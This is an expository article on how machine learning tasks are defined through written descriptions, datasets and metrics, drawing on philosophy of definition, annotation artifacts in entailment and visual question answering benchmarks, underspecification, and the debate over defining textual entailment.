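# Defining a machine learning task: written descriptions, datasets and metrics

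## What a task is and the two ways to define it

A machine learning task is a job for a computer system, stated as a relation between what the system receives and what it should return. Examples include translating a sentence, sorting spam from other email, and writing a caption for a photograph. Researchers define tasks in two ways. An *intensional definition* states in words the condition an answer must meet to be correct. An *extensional definition* lists inputs paired with their correct outputs. Published tasks typically come with both a description of a sentence or two and a dataset of thousands of examples.

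A task's written description and its dataset can define different tasks. The people who build the dataset have to make many choices that the description leaves open, and a system trained on the dataset learns the results of those choices. So a high score on the dataset does not show that the system can do the task described.

### The parts of a task

Image captioning is a convenient example because its description is short. In the conference talk *Targeting the Benchmark*, the computational linguist David Schlangen describes it roughly as follows: given an image of any kind, return a text that describes its content. That sentence is the *task description*. The *input space* is the set of everything the system might receive, here all possible images. The *output space* is the set of everything it might return, here all possible strings of text. Most pairings of an input with an output are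 wrong, such as a photograph of a bus with a sentence about a horse. The *task mapping* is the relation between inputs and correct outputs, which here links each image to text that describes it. Nobody can write this mapping out in full, but people can judge whether a given sentence fits a given image.

A *dataset* is a finite collection of input-output pairs. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) describes a large one for this task. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, wrote just over a million captions for about 164,000 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. People who supply the answers in a dataset are its *annotators*, and the captions these workers wrote serve as reference answers.

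A *model* is the system that performs the task. It is a function with many adjustable numbers that takes an input and returns an output. Training adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs on one part of the dataset come close to the reference answers. Researchers hold back another part for testing. The COCO team kept its test captions private to reduce the risk that developers would fit their models to them.

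A *metric* is the rule that turns a system's outputs into a score. One of COCO's metrics is BLEU, which comes from machine translation. In its simplest form, BLEU is the share of a caption's words that also occur in the reference captions, with a penalty for captions that are too short. One COCO caption reads "A large bus sitting next to a very tall building." Suppose a system returns "A big city bus is parked right beside a skyscraper." The meaning is much the same, but only three of the ten words match (the two a's and "bus"), so the score against that one reference is 0.3.

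A dataset and a metric together form a *benchmark* when a research community uses them to compare its systems. Recent standards separate the description of a task from its metrics. *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology* (2025), from a consortium that runs machine learning benchmarks, calls for a short statement, separate from the metrics, of the input, the expected output and any constraints, such as a limit on power use. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a machine-readable format, has distinct fields for a task's input, output and evaluation, and the evaluation field contains the metric.

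In ordinary training, researchers discard the task description once they have labelled the data. *Learning from Task Descriptions* (2020) criticizes this practice because a person could do the task from the description alone.

### Intension and extension in logic

The two kinds of definition come from logic. Square numbers, for example, can be defined by a rule, that a number is square if it is a whole number multiplied by itself, or by a list, such as 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. The condition in the rule is the intension of "square number", and the numbers that meet it are the extension. A complete list would be a true extensional definition, but the square numbers never end, so any written list is partial and the reader has to infer the rest. A dataset also lists only some of the correct pairs, so machine learning researchers are using the term loosely when they call it an extensional definition.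 In practice it works more like an *ostensive definition*, which defines something by pointing at examples.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap defined the idea of an intension precisely in 1947. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* explains, he treated it as a function from possible states of affairs to extensions. Given a complete description of how things might be, the function returns whatever the term would apply to in that case. "Human" and "featherless biped" have the same extension because they apply to the same creatures in the actual world. They differ in intension because in some other possible state of affairs a different species walks on two legs without feathers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantics*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, he also thought that the rules of a language are enough to fix an intension, while finding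 out the extension may take empirical investigation.

The description "name the tallest building in the world" has meant the same thing for decades, but the right answer was Taipei 101 in 2008 and has been the Burj Khalifa since 2010. A question-answering dataset from 2008 records the right answer for one state of the world, so someone who has only the dataset can't tell that the answer could change.

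The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes two standards for judging a definition. A definition is extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples, and intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones. "George Washington is the first President of the United States" meets only the weaker, extensional standard, because somebody else could have been first. "Water is H2O" meets both, on the view that nothing with a different composition could have been water. "Man is a laughing animal" meets neither.

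If a rule that a model has learned from data agrees with every stored pair, the dataset contains no counterexample to it. This is a weaker condition than extensional adequacy, which also requires the rule to be right about the many actual photographs that nobody collected. A task description goes further and covers any image that someone might present, including images that do not exist yet.

### Schlangen's account of tasks and datasets

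In *Language Tasks and Language Games*, Schlangen (2019) applies this vocabulary to research on natural language processing, where new datasets were appearing constantly and few papers explained what success on them would mean. He defines a language task as a set S of states (the inputs), a set A of actions (the outputs), a function L that maps each state to an action, and a task description that L must conform to. Either set may be infinite, and at least one must contain expressions of natural language. In translation, S consists of expressions in one language and A of expressions in another, and the description requires each output to be a translation of its input.

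The description is usually informal and relies on notions from outside the definition, such as "translation" or "is true of". The formal part of the four-part definition specifies only the structure of the task and leaves its content to the description. Readers must therefore already know what a translation is before they can use the definition to check a pair of sentences.

A dataset X is then a set of examples of the mapping, under an assumption that Schlangen writes as

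(x, y) ∈ X → y = L(x)

The formula means that if the pair of x and y is in the dataset, then y is the output that the task mapping assigns to x. The arrow runs in only one direction, so the dataset need not contain every correct pair, or a fair sample of them. A dataset with a single correct pair would satisfy the formula. The formula is an assumption about the data, and it may be false because annotators make mistakes.

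Captioning poses another problem for defining a task as a function L. A function returns one output for each input x, but COCO stores at least five captions for every image, and they cannot all equal L(x). Schlangen (2024), in *LLMs as Function Approximators*, acknowledges that a task like summarisation is better described as a mapping from a text to a set of acceptable summaries.

The account does not depend on language, and *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020), a survey of how researchers make and use datasets, extends it to the rest of machine learning. The paper drops the requirement about natural language and keeps an input space, an output space and an expected mapping between them. For speech recognition, the paper's example, the intensional definition is that the output transcribes the audio signal in the input, and the extensional definition is the set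 of input-output pairs in the dataset. Those pairs conform to the intensional definition "if valid", so the agreement between the two definitions depends on the dataset's validity.

The best-known older definition, given by Mitchell (1997) in *Lecture slides for textbook Machine Learning*, divides the subject differently. It describes learning as improvement at a task T, by a performance measure P, through experience E, with the game of checkers as an example. For captioning, the training pairs provide E, the test pairs and the metric provide P, and T is still a phrase in English. The University of Washington's *Introduction to Computational Linguistics* quotes Mitchell's remark that once all three are fully specified "the learning problem is well defined", and then raises the question of how the dataset models the task, which Mitchell's definition does not cover.

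### From description to score

*Targeting the Benchmark* (Schlangen, 2020) uses the term *collection instruction* for the wording given to the people who gather or label the data. Annotators rarely work from the task description itself, which may contain technical terms, so somebody has to turn it into a request they can act on before the dataset is built.

The published version of the paper, Schlangen (2021), illustrates this with entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The task description is "classification of entailment relations between sentence pairs". Annotators get a plainer instruction, which is to mark whether a situation that fits sentence A "could normally also be described by sentence B".

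These requests differ slightly. Let sentence A be "A man plays a guitar on a stage" and sentence B be "A man performs for an audience". By the strict definition, A does not entail B, because the man could be rehearsing in an empty hall. But B could normally describe a situation that fits A, so a careful annotator may well answer yes. If so, the dataset stores "yes" as the correct output for this pair.

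For a task with a few fixed labels, the metric is often accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the model's label matches the stored one. A model that applied the strict definition would be marked wrong on the guitar pair. If another model matches 870 of 1,000 stored labels, its accuracy is 87%. This score directly measures agreement with people who followed the collection instruction. It supports a claim about entailment only to the extent that the same pairs count as entailment under both the instruction and the description. Perhaps researchers wanted the looser notion, since people reason about normal situations more often than about logically possible ones, in which case the description needs rewriting.

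The COCO captions went through the same steps. The description asks for a text about the content of an image. Chen and colleagues gave their annotators seven instructions:

- describe all the important parts of the scene
- leave out unimportant details
- do not begin with "There is"
- do not describe what might have happened in the past or future
- do not describe what a person might say
- do not give people proper names
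- use at least eight words

The first two instructions are a reasonable reading of the description, but the others add requirements that it doesn't imply. For example, "Two giraffes eat leaves from a tree" could be a good description of a photograph, but it breaks the instructions because it has only seven words.

The last step, from metric to score, also depends on choices such as how many references to use. Chen and colleagues collected one extra human caption for each test image and scored it as if a machine had written it. On the version of BLEU that compares runs of up to four words, the human captions scored 0.217 when each image had five reference captions. On a random subset of 5,000 images with 40 references each, they scored 0.471. The score rose because the extra references allowed more of the captions' phrases to match, not because the captions were better.

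### Verification and validation

A dataset can fall short of its description in two ways, and Schlangen names a check for each. *Verification* is checking that individual pairs are correct according to the task description. For captions, this means deciding whether each sentence describes its image. If researchers collect the data specially for the task, verification amounts to quality control on the annotators' work, for which standard methods exist.

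*Validation* means arguing that the dataset as a whole represents the described task well. It is less formal than verification. Schlangen gives the example of a captioning dataset in which every image shows a giraffe and every caption is accurate. Each pair passes verification, but the dataset represents image description in general poorly, because a model could learn everything in it and still be unable to describe a photograph of a kitchen.

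The same dataset might be a good example of a different task, giraffe image description. Validation therefore always depends on which description one has in mind, and one cannot tell from the pairs whether the builders meant to cover all images or only giraffes. Conversely, a dataset with a wide and sensible range of images, one in twenty of them miscaptioned, has a problem with verification and perhaps none with validation.

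(The terminology isn't uniform. When Paullada and colleagues write that pairs conform to the definition "if valid", they are talking about what Schlangen calls verification.)

Whether a dataset represents a task well depends on what the task is for. For a task with a direct use, such as transcribing speech, Paullada and colleagues want the dataset to sufficiently represent the data that systems would receive in production. COCO shows how hard this standard is to apply to a description as broad as "an image of any kind". Its builders searched Flickr for pairs of 80 object categories and various types of scene, because they wanted several objects together in natural surroundings. This is a sensible way to find everyday photographs, but it will hardly ever find other kinds of image, such as X-rays or circuit diagrams.

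Schlangen adds a check that uses a model, which is to remove information the task should require and see whether the model can still do well. In his example, which again involves giraffes, the task is to decide whether a sentence is true of an image, and the true sentences in the dataset happen to be exactly those that mention giraffes. A model could then get every answer right by looking for the word and ignoring the image. All the pairs may be correct, so verification would find nothing wrong. No example in the dataset contradicts the rule "true if it mentions a giraffe", but a photograph of an empty street paired with a sentence about a giraffe would refute it.

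## What a dataset leaves undecided

COCO contains almost none of the images that a captioning system will be given in use. Because the dataset defines captioning by example, a learner has to infer from its image-caption pairs how to caption new images.

People learn many words from examples. A child who has met a few dogs can usually recognise the next one without having seen every dog or been told what makes something a dog. But examples can also teach a rule that fits them and fails on other cases. "Featherless biped" picks out the humans among the ordinary creatures of Athens. In an old story, Plato defined man this way, Diogenes presented a plucked chicken as Plato's man, and Plato then added "with broad flat nails" to the definition. The Athenians already knew that the chicken wasn't human, so they evidently understood the word in some other way. A model trained on the creatures of Athens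 might well learn "featherless biped", and nothing in its training data would count against the rule.

### Counting the mappings that fit

Suppose a task has N possible inputs and k possible labels, and a dataset gives the correct label for m of the inputs. A mapping that fits the dataset must agree with it on those m inputs, and may assign any of the k labels to each of the other N − m. The number of mappings that fit is therefore

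k^(N − m)

A spam filter might receive four yes-or-no facts about an email: whether it contains a link, whether the sender is in the address book, whether it has an attachment, and whether the subject line is in capitals. The filter can then distinguish only 2^4 = 16 different emails. If annotators label ten of these as spam or not spam, each of the remaining six could still be either, so 2^6 = 64 mappings fit the labels perfectly.

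Each of the six unlabelled emails is spam in 32 of the 64 mappings and not spam in the other 32. If the annotators label one of the six, 32 mappings remain, and each of the other five emails is spam in 16 of them. By this count, a label gives no information about any email except the one it is attached to.

It also makes no difference which mapping the learner picks. Across the 64 candidates for the intended mapping, its pick is right about all six emails in one case, wrong about one email in 6 cases, two emails in 15 cases and three emails in 20 cases. The counts then fall symmetrically to one case in which it is wrong about all six. On average it gets three of the six wrong, as it would by tossing a coin. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, work through a smaller case with bowls of oatmeal, where six of eight possible bowls have labels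 and four mappings remain. Both examples are simple versions of the no-free-lunch theorems from the 1990s. Averaged over all possible mappings, every learning algorithm has the same expected error on inputs outside its training data, even one that predicts the opposite of whatever pattern the data shows.

The averaging treats every mapping as equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this assumption is unmotivated and in effect presupposes that learning is impossible. They accept the weaker conclusion that any method that goes from data alone to a conclusion must favour some mappings over others. This preference is the method's *inductive bias*. The count measures how much the data leaves open and does not predict what a particular learner will do.

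### Grue and quus

Philosophers met the same problem in a different form, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* sets out the best-known version. Every emerald examined so far has been green. Goodman calls a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain time, say the start of 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald in the records is therefore both green and grue, so the records support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But for an emerald first examined in 2030, the first hypothesis predicts green and the second predicts blue.

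A gemmologist's notebook of emeralds and their colours is a small dataset. Holding back some of its pages as a test set doesn't help distinguish the two rules, because those pages also date from before 2030 and both rules give the right answer for every item on them.

Goodman argued that "grue" can't be ruled out just because its definition mentions a date. He introduced a companion word, "bleen", which applies to blue things examined before t and to green things otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so for that speaker the definition of "green" mentions a date. Goodman settled for preferring "green" because of what he called entrenchment, meaning that people have used "green" in a great many past generalisations and "grue" in hardly any. Entrenchment depends on how the people doing the classifying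 have used these words, which the notebook doesn't record.

Saul Kripke's puzzle, from 1982, is about arithmetic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) presents it, someone who has only ever added small numbers works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person had always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. In that case the right answer is 5. All the person's earlier sums fit both functions. The person may reply that they had a general instruction in mind, but the sceptic can reinterpret the instruction in the same way. Kripke considers several other replies, including that addition is simpler and that the person is disposed to give the sum, and finds that none of them rules out quus. (He did not accept that words therefore mean nothing, a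 conclusion he called "insane and intolerable".)

Goodman asks which prediction the evidence supports, whereas Kripke asks what makes it true that a person meant one rule rather than another. Both questions arise for a dataset of sums below 57. Its developers can state in words that they want addition, although Kripke's sceptic would also question what makes those words mean addition.

### What narrows the choice in practice

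The learner's design partly determines which candidate a working system uses. Suppose the designer of the spam filter allows only rules that depend on a single fact, such as "spam if it contains a link" or "spam if it contains no link", plus the two rules that give every email the same label. That makes ten rules. Any two of them agree on at most eight of the 16 emails, so no two can both fit all ten labels, and at most one of the 64 candidates remains.

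This came from the designer, though, not from the data. Suppose the intended rule is "spam if it contains a link and the sender is not in the address book", which is not among the ten. It differs from "spam if it contains a link" on only four of the 16 emails. If all four are among the six unlabeled emails, the filter will fit its data perfectly but misclassify every email from a known sender that contains a link.

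Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard methods work like this filter. They take the data and a set of candidate rules as inputs, and their mathematical guarantees are relative to that set. A common softer approach is to prefer simple rules. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), inductive learning provably works if the learner selects the simplest theory that fits the examples and the environment has some structure. Which theory counts as simplest depends on the vocabulary, as "grue" shows. For a neural network, the vocabulary is whatever features its architecture and training make easy to compute, which may not be the ones a person would use.

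Assuming that future inputs come from the same probability distribution as the data also narrows the choice. Under that assumption, a model with a true error rate of 0.3% would make no mistakes on 1,000 independently drawn held-out examples only about 5% of the time. A perfect score is then good evidence that the model rarely errs on inputs of that kind. It is no evidence about inputs that the distribution never produces, and it does not show which of the remaining rules the model has learned.

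### Rival mappings in entailment data

A *rival mapping* is a different rule that gives the same answers as the intended one on the examples in the dataset. Grue is an artificial example. In real datasets, rival mappings often come from the habits of the people who produced the data, and they may match most but not all of the dataset's answers.

SNLI, a large entailment dataset from 2015, is the classic case. Crowd workers read a sentence (the premise), usually an image caption, and wrote three more: one that was definitely true given the premise, one that might be true, and one that was definitely not true. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the workers' sentences alone. Whether "nobody is outside" is a contradiction depends on the premise, yet the classifier got 67.0% of the SNLI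 test labels right without seeing the premises. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, it got 53.9% and 52.3%. Always giving the most common label would have scored about 35%.

The classifier had learned the workers' shortcuts. To write a contradiction, workers often added "no" or "nobody", or described somebody sleeping, which contradicts any activity. To write something that might be true, they added a cause or a purpose, and these sentences tended to be longer. Some of these habits may come from the collection instruction. Its worked example turned "Two dogs are running through a field" into "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the strongest signs of entailment.

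All of these sentences may have the right label, so they would pass verification. To estimate how far full models relied on the cues, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into easy items, which the premise-blind classifier had labeled correctly, and hard items, which it had not. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Items without obvious cues may also be harder to reason about, which could explain part of the gap. Deleting the easy items from the training data can create new cues. If researchers remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels.

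*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers that never see the premise also do well on entailment data written by language models instead of crowd workers. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences worked better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, perhaps because the models' sentences have similar patterns. SNLI is still in use, and in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) the top cues for contradiction are "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

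### Questions answered without the picture

In visual question answering, a system receives an image and a question about it. The first large dataset for the task, VQA, used COCO photographs. Workers could see the photograph while they wrote the question, so they asked, for example, whether there was a clock tower in the picture when there was one. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%, and that "tennis" was correct for 41% of those that began "What sport is". A model given only the questions scored 48.2% overall, compared with 60.4% for that year's VQA challenge winner, which also used the images.

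Goyal and colleagues then rebuilt the dataset. For each question, workers looked at 24 similar photographs and chose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that ignores the image must give the same answer for both photographs, so it gets at least one wrong. Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions. It is hard, for example, to find one in which the banana is not yellow. The challenge winner's score dropped to 54.2% on the rebuilt data and recovered to 59.1% after the model was trained on that data. With the same training, the question-only model still reached 43.0%, so the rebuilding had weakened the rival mapping without removing it. Paullada and colleagues describe another reworked version, VQA-CP, as a cautionary tale because it turned out to have spurious cues of its own.

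Those models were tiny by present standards, but current ones also score well without the visual input. *Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models on the questions and answer options from three video benchmarks, without the videos.

| Accuracy without the video (%) | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5 | 48.2 | 41.0 | 57.1 |
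| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3 | 52.7 | 61.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2 | 61.1 | 63.4 |

Some of these answers are lucky guesses. If Gemini worked out some answers and guessed at random on the rest, its scores imply that it worked out about 44%, 57% and 54% of the answers. One question asks what a person relies on while descending a cliff, and "a rope" is a sensible answer without any video. That answer would be wrong if the climber were holding a chain, but it will rarely be marked wrong in a benchmark with few such climbers.

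VideoMME tried to filter out questions that the leading model at the time could answer without seeing the video. Newer models know more and are better at eliminating implausible options, so they can answer some of the remaining questions without the video too. The rival mappings that a dataset allows in practice therefore depend on the learner, and filtering with one generation of models may not remove the shortcuts that the next generation can use.

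The cues can also be purely statistical. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) found that in the depth questions of CV-Bench, a test of spatial understanding, books were the nearer object in 60 of the 64 questions where they were an option, and a bookcase was the farther object in all 42 of its questions. A model could therefore do well by always picking books and never picking a bookcase. On another spatial benchmark, VSI-Bench, training on similar data raised a model's score by 20.4 points with the images and by 18.8 points without them. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large benchmark on chest X-rays, with the images removed. On the held-out test questions, it beat every frontier model they compared it with, and it beat human radiologists by more than 10% on average.

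Careful construction can help. Some benchmarks test whether a model notices that a question has no answer in the image. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) reports that in one existing test set, whose builders had made questions unanswerable by editing the text in standard ways, a text-only classifier could separate these questions from the others perfectly. On a purpose-built replacement, question-only and image-only classifiers were right about 48% of the time, which is close to chance.

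### Models that tie on the test set

In these examples, a model that uses the cue may outscore one that does not on the test set. Different mappings can also get the same test score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain.

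*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes fifty image classifiers with the same design and training data. They differed only in the random seed, which sets a model's starting numbers and the order of the training examples. The fifty were practically equivalent on the standard test images. On versions of those images with blur, pixelation or altered contrast, their accuracies varied more, in some tests by orders of magnitude. A model that did well on one kind of corruption did not necessarily do well on another.

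The same thing happened in medical research systems. Models for detecting eye disease performed equally well on ordinary test images, but their performance varied more than expected on images from a type of camera not used in training. Models for skin conditions had similar overall accuracy, but their accuracy on individual skin types varied. A hospital that chose among these models by test score would leave these differences, which matter to its patients, more or less to chance. In language models, the random seed affected how much a model relied on correlations between gender and occupation.

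These models date from 2020, and larger pretrained models have since replaced them for many purposes. But the team found a similar pattern in an image model pretrained on 300 million images, so scale alone did not remove the effect, at least at that size.

### Does the undecided part do any harm?

Learned models usually generalise well, despite the number of mappings that fit their training data. For example, adding two numbers of up to four digits gives 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. After a thousand worked examples, the number of mappings that still fit has more than 430 million digits, and almost none of those mappings get even half of the other problems right. Neural networks trained on sums nevertheless learn to add. Larger networks can represent more of the bad mappings, yet they tend to generalise better than small ones. Researchers have deliberately produced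 networks that fit their training data but do no better than chance on new data, which shows that networks can learn such mappings and that ordinary training avoids them.

This is a good argument against treating all the mappings as equally likely. It is weaker as an argument that the undecided part is harmless, because "generalises well" normally means "does well on held-out data from the same source". The text-only X-ray model generalised very well in that sense because the test questions contained the same cues as the training questions, but it had not learned to read X-rays.

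A stronger form of the objection is that capable models come to use the intended information anyway. *Chimera* (2025) offers some support. It tested 15 open vision-language models with blank images in place of diagrams, estimated the effect of language shortcuts at about 15%, and found it mainly in the smaller models. A high score without the image also does not show that a model ignores the image when it has one, just as a person who can guess that the climber is using a rope may still look at the picture.

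To find out, one has to change the image so that the rival rule and the intended one give different answers. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) did this by replacing the object that a question was about with something else, so that the correct answer became "no". Six open models still answered "yes" between 27% and 63% of the time. In the Qwen3-VL family, the rate was 27% for the smallest model and 35% for the largest, which doesn't fit the idea that scale solves the problem. So the models did use the image, but often not to check for the object they were asked about.

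Training data seems to affect this too. Zhang and colleagues removed from a training set the questions that a language model could answer from the text alone, which left 69.1% of it. Training on the remainder raised scores on video benchmarks by up to 6.2 points compared with training on the full set. This improvement, despite the loss of almost a third of the data, suggests that the text cues were harmful.

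Datasets also leave out some inputs entirely. In a visual question answering dataset, every question comes with an image, so the examples don't show what a system should do when the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues asked frontier models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images without attaching any. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When the team asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose skin photographs that did not exist, melanoma was among its common answers. A patient whose photograph had failed to upload could get the same answer.

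## What a written description can fix

Adding a sentence to the task description that tells the system to say when there is no image would settle the case of the missing photograph. Developers could also add examples to the dataset, but only after someone noticed that it contained no such cases. A written description can cover cases that nobody has collected if its wording is general enough.

### What a description has to state

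A complete task description states six things:

- which inputs count
- what form the output takes
- what relation between input and output makes the output correct
- what context and background knowledge the answer may draw on
- whose judgement decides doubtful cases
- what the task excludes

Inputs and outputs are hard to leave out of a description, since nobody can write the software without them. Writers are more likely to forget the background knowledge and the judge, because they usually share a background with the colleagues who will read the description.

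PASCAL, a European research network, ran the first Recognising Textual Entailment challenge in 2005. For each item, systems had to decide whether a short text, T, entails a usually shorter sentence, H, called the hypothesis. The organisers wrote down more about the task than most do, and the rules in *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006) cover all six points.

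| Part of the description | What the organisers specified |
|---|---|
| Inputs | One or two sentences of general news, with a hypothesis |
| Output | True or False |
| Relation | H is "most likely true" given T |
| Background knowledge | Common knowledge of the news domain, but no highly specific facts |
| Judge | A typical human reader |
| Exclusions | Differences of tense; vague cases, where H is possible but not clearly very probable |

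### The dispute over textual entailment

By the strict definition, a text T entails a hypothesis H only if H must be true whenever T is. Dagan and colleagues wanted a looser definition, under which T entails H if a typical reader of T "would infer that H is most likely true". One of their texts mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. In theory, he could have been wounded in the shooting and died in 1994, so the pair is False under the strict definition, but the annotators marked it True.

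The looseness served the seven applications from which the organisers drew their pairs, among them question answering and machine translation. If someone asks who painted "The Scream", a sentence about "'The Scream' by Edvard Munch" is a good answer, and a system that rejected it over some remote possibility would be useless.

They didn't regard the wording as final. PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) contain an earlier version, in which T entails H if one can infer the meaning of H from the meaning of T as people would typically interpret it. The workshop also held a panel on refining the definition.

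Two months later three linguists at the Palo Alto Research Center took up the question. Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005), in *Local Textual Inference*, argued that the organisers should mark out more precisely what counts as linguistic knowledge. They distinguished three kinds of inference that a reader can draw from a text:

- An *entailment* follows from what the author asserts. If Bill murdered John, then Bill killed John.
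- A *conventional implicature* is something the author is committed to through the choice of words, without asserting it. "Kerry realized that Bush was right" commits the author to Bush being right, and so does "Kerry didn't realize that Bush was right".
- A *conversational implicature* rests on the assumption that a cooperative author says as much as they know. "Some soldiers were killed" suggests that not all of them were, but the author can go on to say that all of them may be dead without contradicting anything.

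Zaenen and colleagues were willing to count all three in a task that gives systems only a sentence or two. They also accepted some world knowledge, such as the fact that Baghdad is in Iraq, but wanted the organisers to define it more explicitly.

Their best evidence was a pair of labels from the challenge's development data. In one item, T mentions cows suffering from "BSE – the so-called mad cow disease", and H says that bovine spongiform encephalopathy is another name for mad cow disease. The annotators marked it True, although a reader has to know what BSE stands for, and the letters can also stand for the Bombay Stock Exchange or breast self-examination. In the other item, T mentions Kurt Cobain, the leader of Nirvana, and his "Teen Spirit" coda, and H says that "Smells Like Teen Spirit" is a song by Nirvana. The annotators marked it False. It is hard to see why a reader may expand "BSE"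 but not "Teen Spirit".

The guidelines don't resolve this. Annotators could assume that a company has a CEO and that the CEO is an employee, but not that Yahoo bought Overture for $1.63 billion. The full name of a cattle disease and the full title of a rock song fall somewhere between these examples.

Other disputed labels had different causes, and a sharper definition would not have prevented all of them. The annotators accepted that "Green card is now difficult to receive" follows from "Green cards are becoming more difficult to obtain". This is just a mistake, since something can become more difficult and still be easy. In another item, a South Korean minister says that his country won't change its plan to send 3,000 soldiers to Iraq, and the annotators accepted that South Korea "continues to send troops". Zaenen and colleagues objected that South Korea might not have sent any yet. But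 the guidelines told annotators to ignore tense, because T and H might come from documents of different dates, so the annotators may have chosen this label by following the rules.

The definition also doesn't settle whether a typical reader would believe the sources quoted in a text. One text reports that a statement said to be from al Qaida claimed the kidnapping of an American in Riyadh, and the annotators accepted that a kidnapping had taken place. Zaenen and colleagues were prepared to assume that the author of a text is trustworthy, but not the sources that the author quotes. The labelling doesn't look like a mistake, because Dagan and colleagues give a similar example, in which the text says "the government claims" that two out of three Americans are fat and the annotators accepted the claim as true.

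Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, argued the opposing case. His 2006 talk abstract, *Robust Textual Inference*, described the task as drawing conclusions from a text "as a human would", using whatever common sense this requires. That year he also wrote a reply to Zaenen and colleagues whose title includes the phrase "you know it when you see it". As Pavlick and Kwiatkowski summarise the argument in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Manning opposed prescribing which inferences a reader may draw in a given context. He thought that annotation should be natural for untrained people, and that the field should model the inferences people make in practical settings, including implicatures.

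Both sides counted implicatures and preferred the word "inference" to "entailment", but they differed over how much a specialist should settle in advance. Manning's approach is cheaper and closer to how people will use the systems, and untrained annotators would probably struggle to tell a conventional implicature from a conversational one. Its weakness is that people draw different inferences from the same text. A Nirvana fan and a dairy farmer, for example, will each find their own answers to the two disputed items natural.

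### Which side later datasets took

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski find no formal consensus since then, but a clear drift towards Manning's position. NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011) still gives the 2006 definition as the standard one. The large datasets SNLI (which Manning helped create) and MultiNLI came later. Their builders prioritised natural inferences over rigorous guidelines and largely let crowd workers decide what follows from a premise.

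The task changed between the first recognising textual entailment challenge and MultiNLI. Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, reproduces a MultiNLI item whose premise is that tax records show Waters earned around $65,000 in 2000. The hypothesis is that the records "show clearly that he earned a lovely $65k", and the label is entailment. The guidelines of the first challenge required False whenever a reader could not infer part of the hypothesis from the premise, and nothing in this premise supports "lovely", though most readers would let it pass. Poliak notes that many papers nevertheless treat "recognising textual entailment" and "natural language inference" as two names for one task.

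When the description is this loose, the dataset effectively defines the task. In *Natural Language Inference*, a dissertation that Manning supervised, MacCartney (2009) observes that the challenges left the scope of world knowledge unspecified. He adds that each set of problems is to some extent an implicit definition of the task, with the objective of answering as many of them correctly as possible. The choice of problems also hides some of the looseness. Dagan and colleagues discarded about a third of their original pairs because the judges disagreed or the pair seemed controversial. Outside teams who judged parts of the remainder agreed with the labels at least 91% of the time, but the original judges had already agreed on those pairs.

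### Repairing the definition

A definition can become sharper without a taxonomy of inferences. In *Defining Textual Entailment*, Korman, Mack and colleagues keep the appeal to a typical reader and use a series of invented counterexamples to repair the wording.

Anyone who reads "Lions are dangerous" would infer "I am reading something right now", yet the text doesn't entail it. So the inference has to start from T, not from the fact that one has just read T. This also explains an item from the third challenge, where T describes Boris Becker as a former professional tennis player and H calls him a Wimbledon champion. The label is "not entailed" because many readers know that H is true but didn't learn it from T. The inference also has to start from what T means. A reader of "All your base are belong to us" may well conclude that the author isn't a native speaker of English, but only from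 the grammar.

The next example pairs the text "Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath" with the hypothesis that Charles does not have ablutophobia, an extreme fear of bathing. The hypothesis does seem to follow, but hardly any reader would think of it. Korman and colleagues therefore replace "would infer" with "would be justified in inferring".

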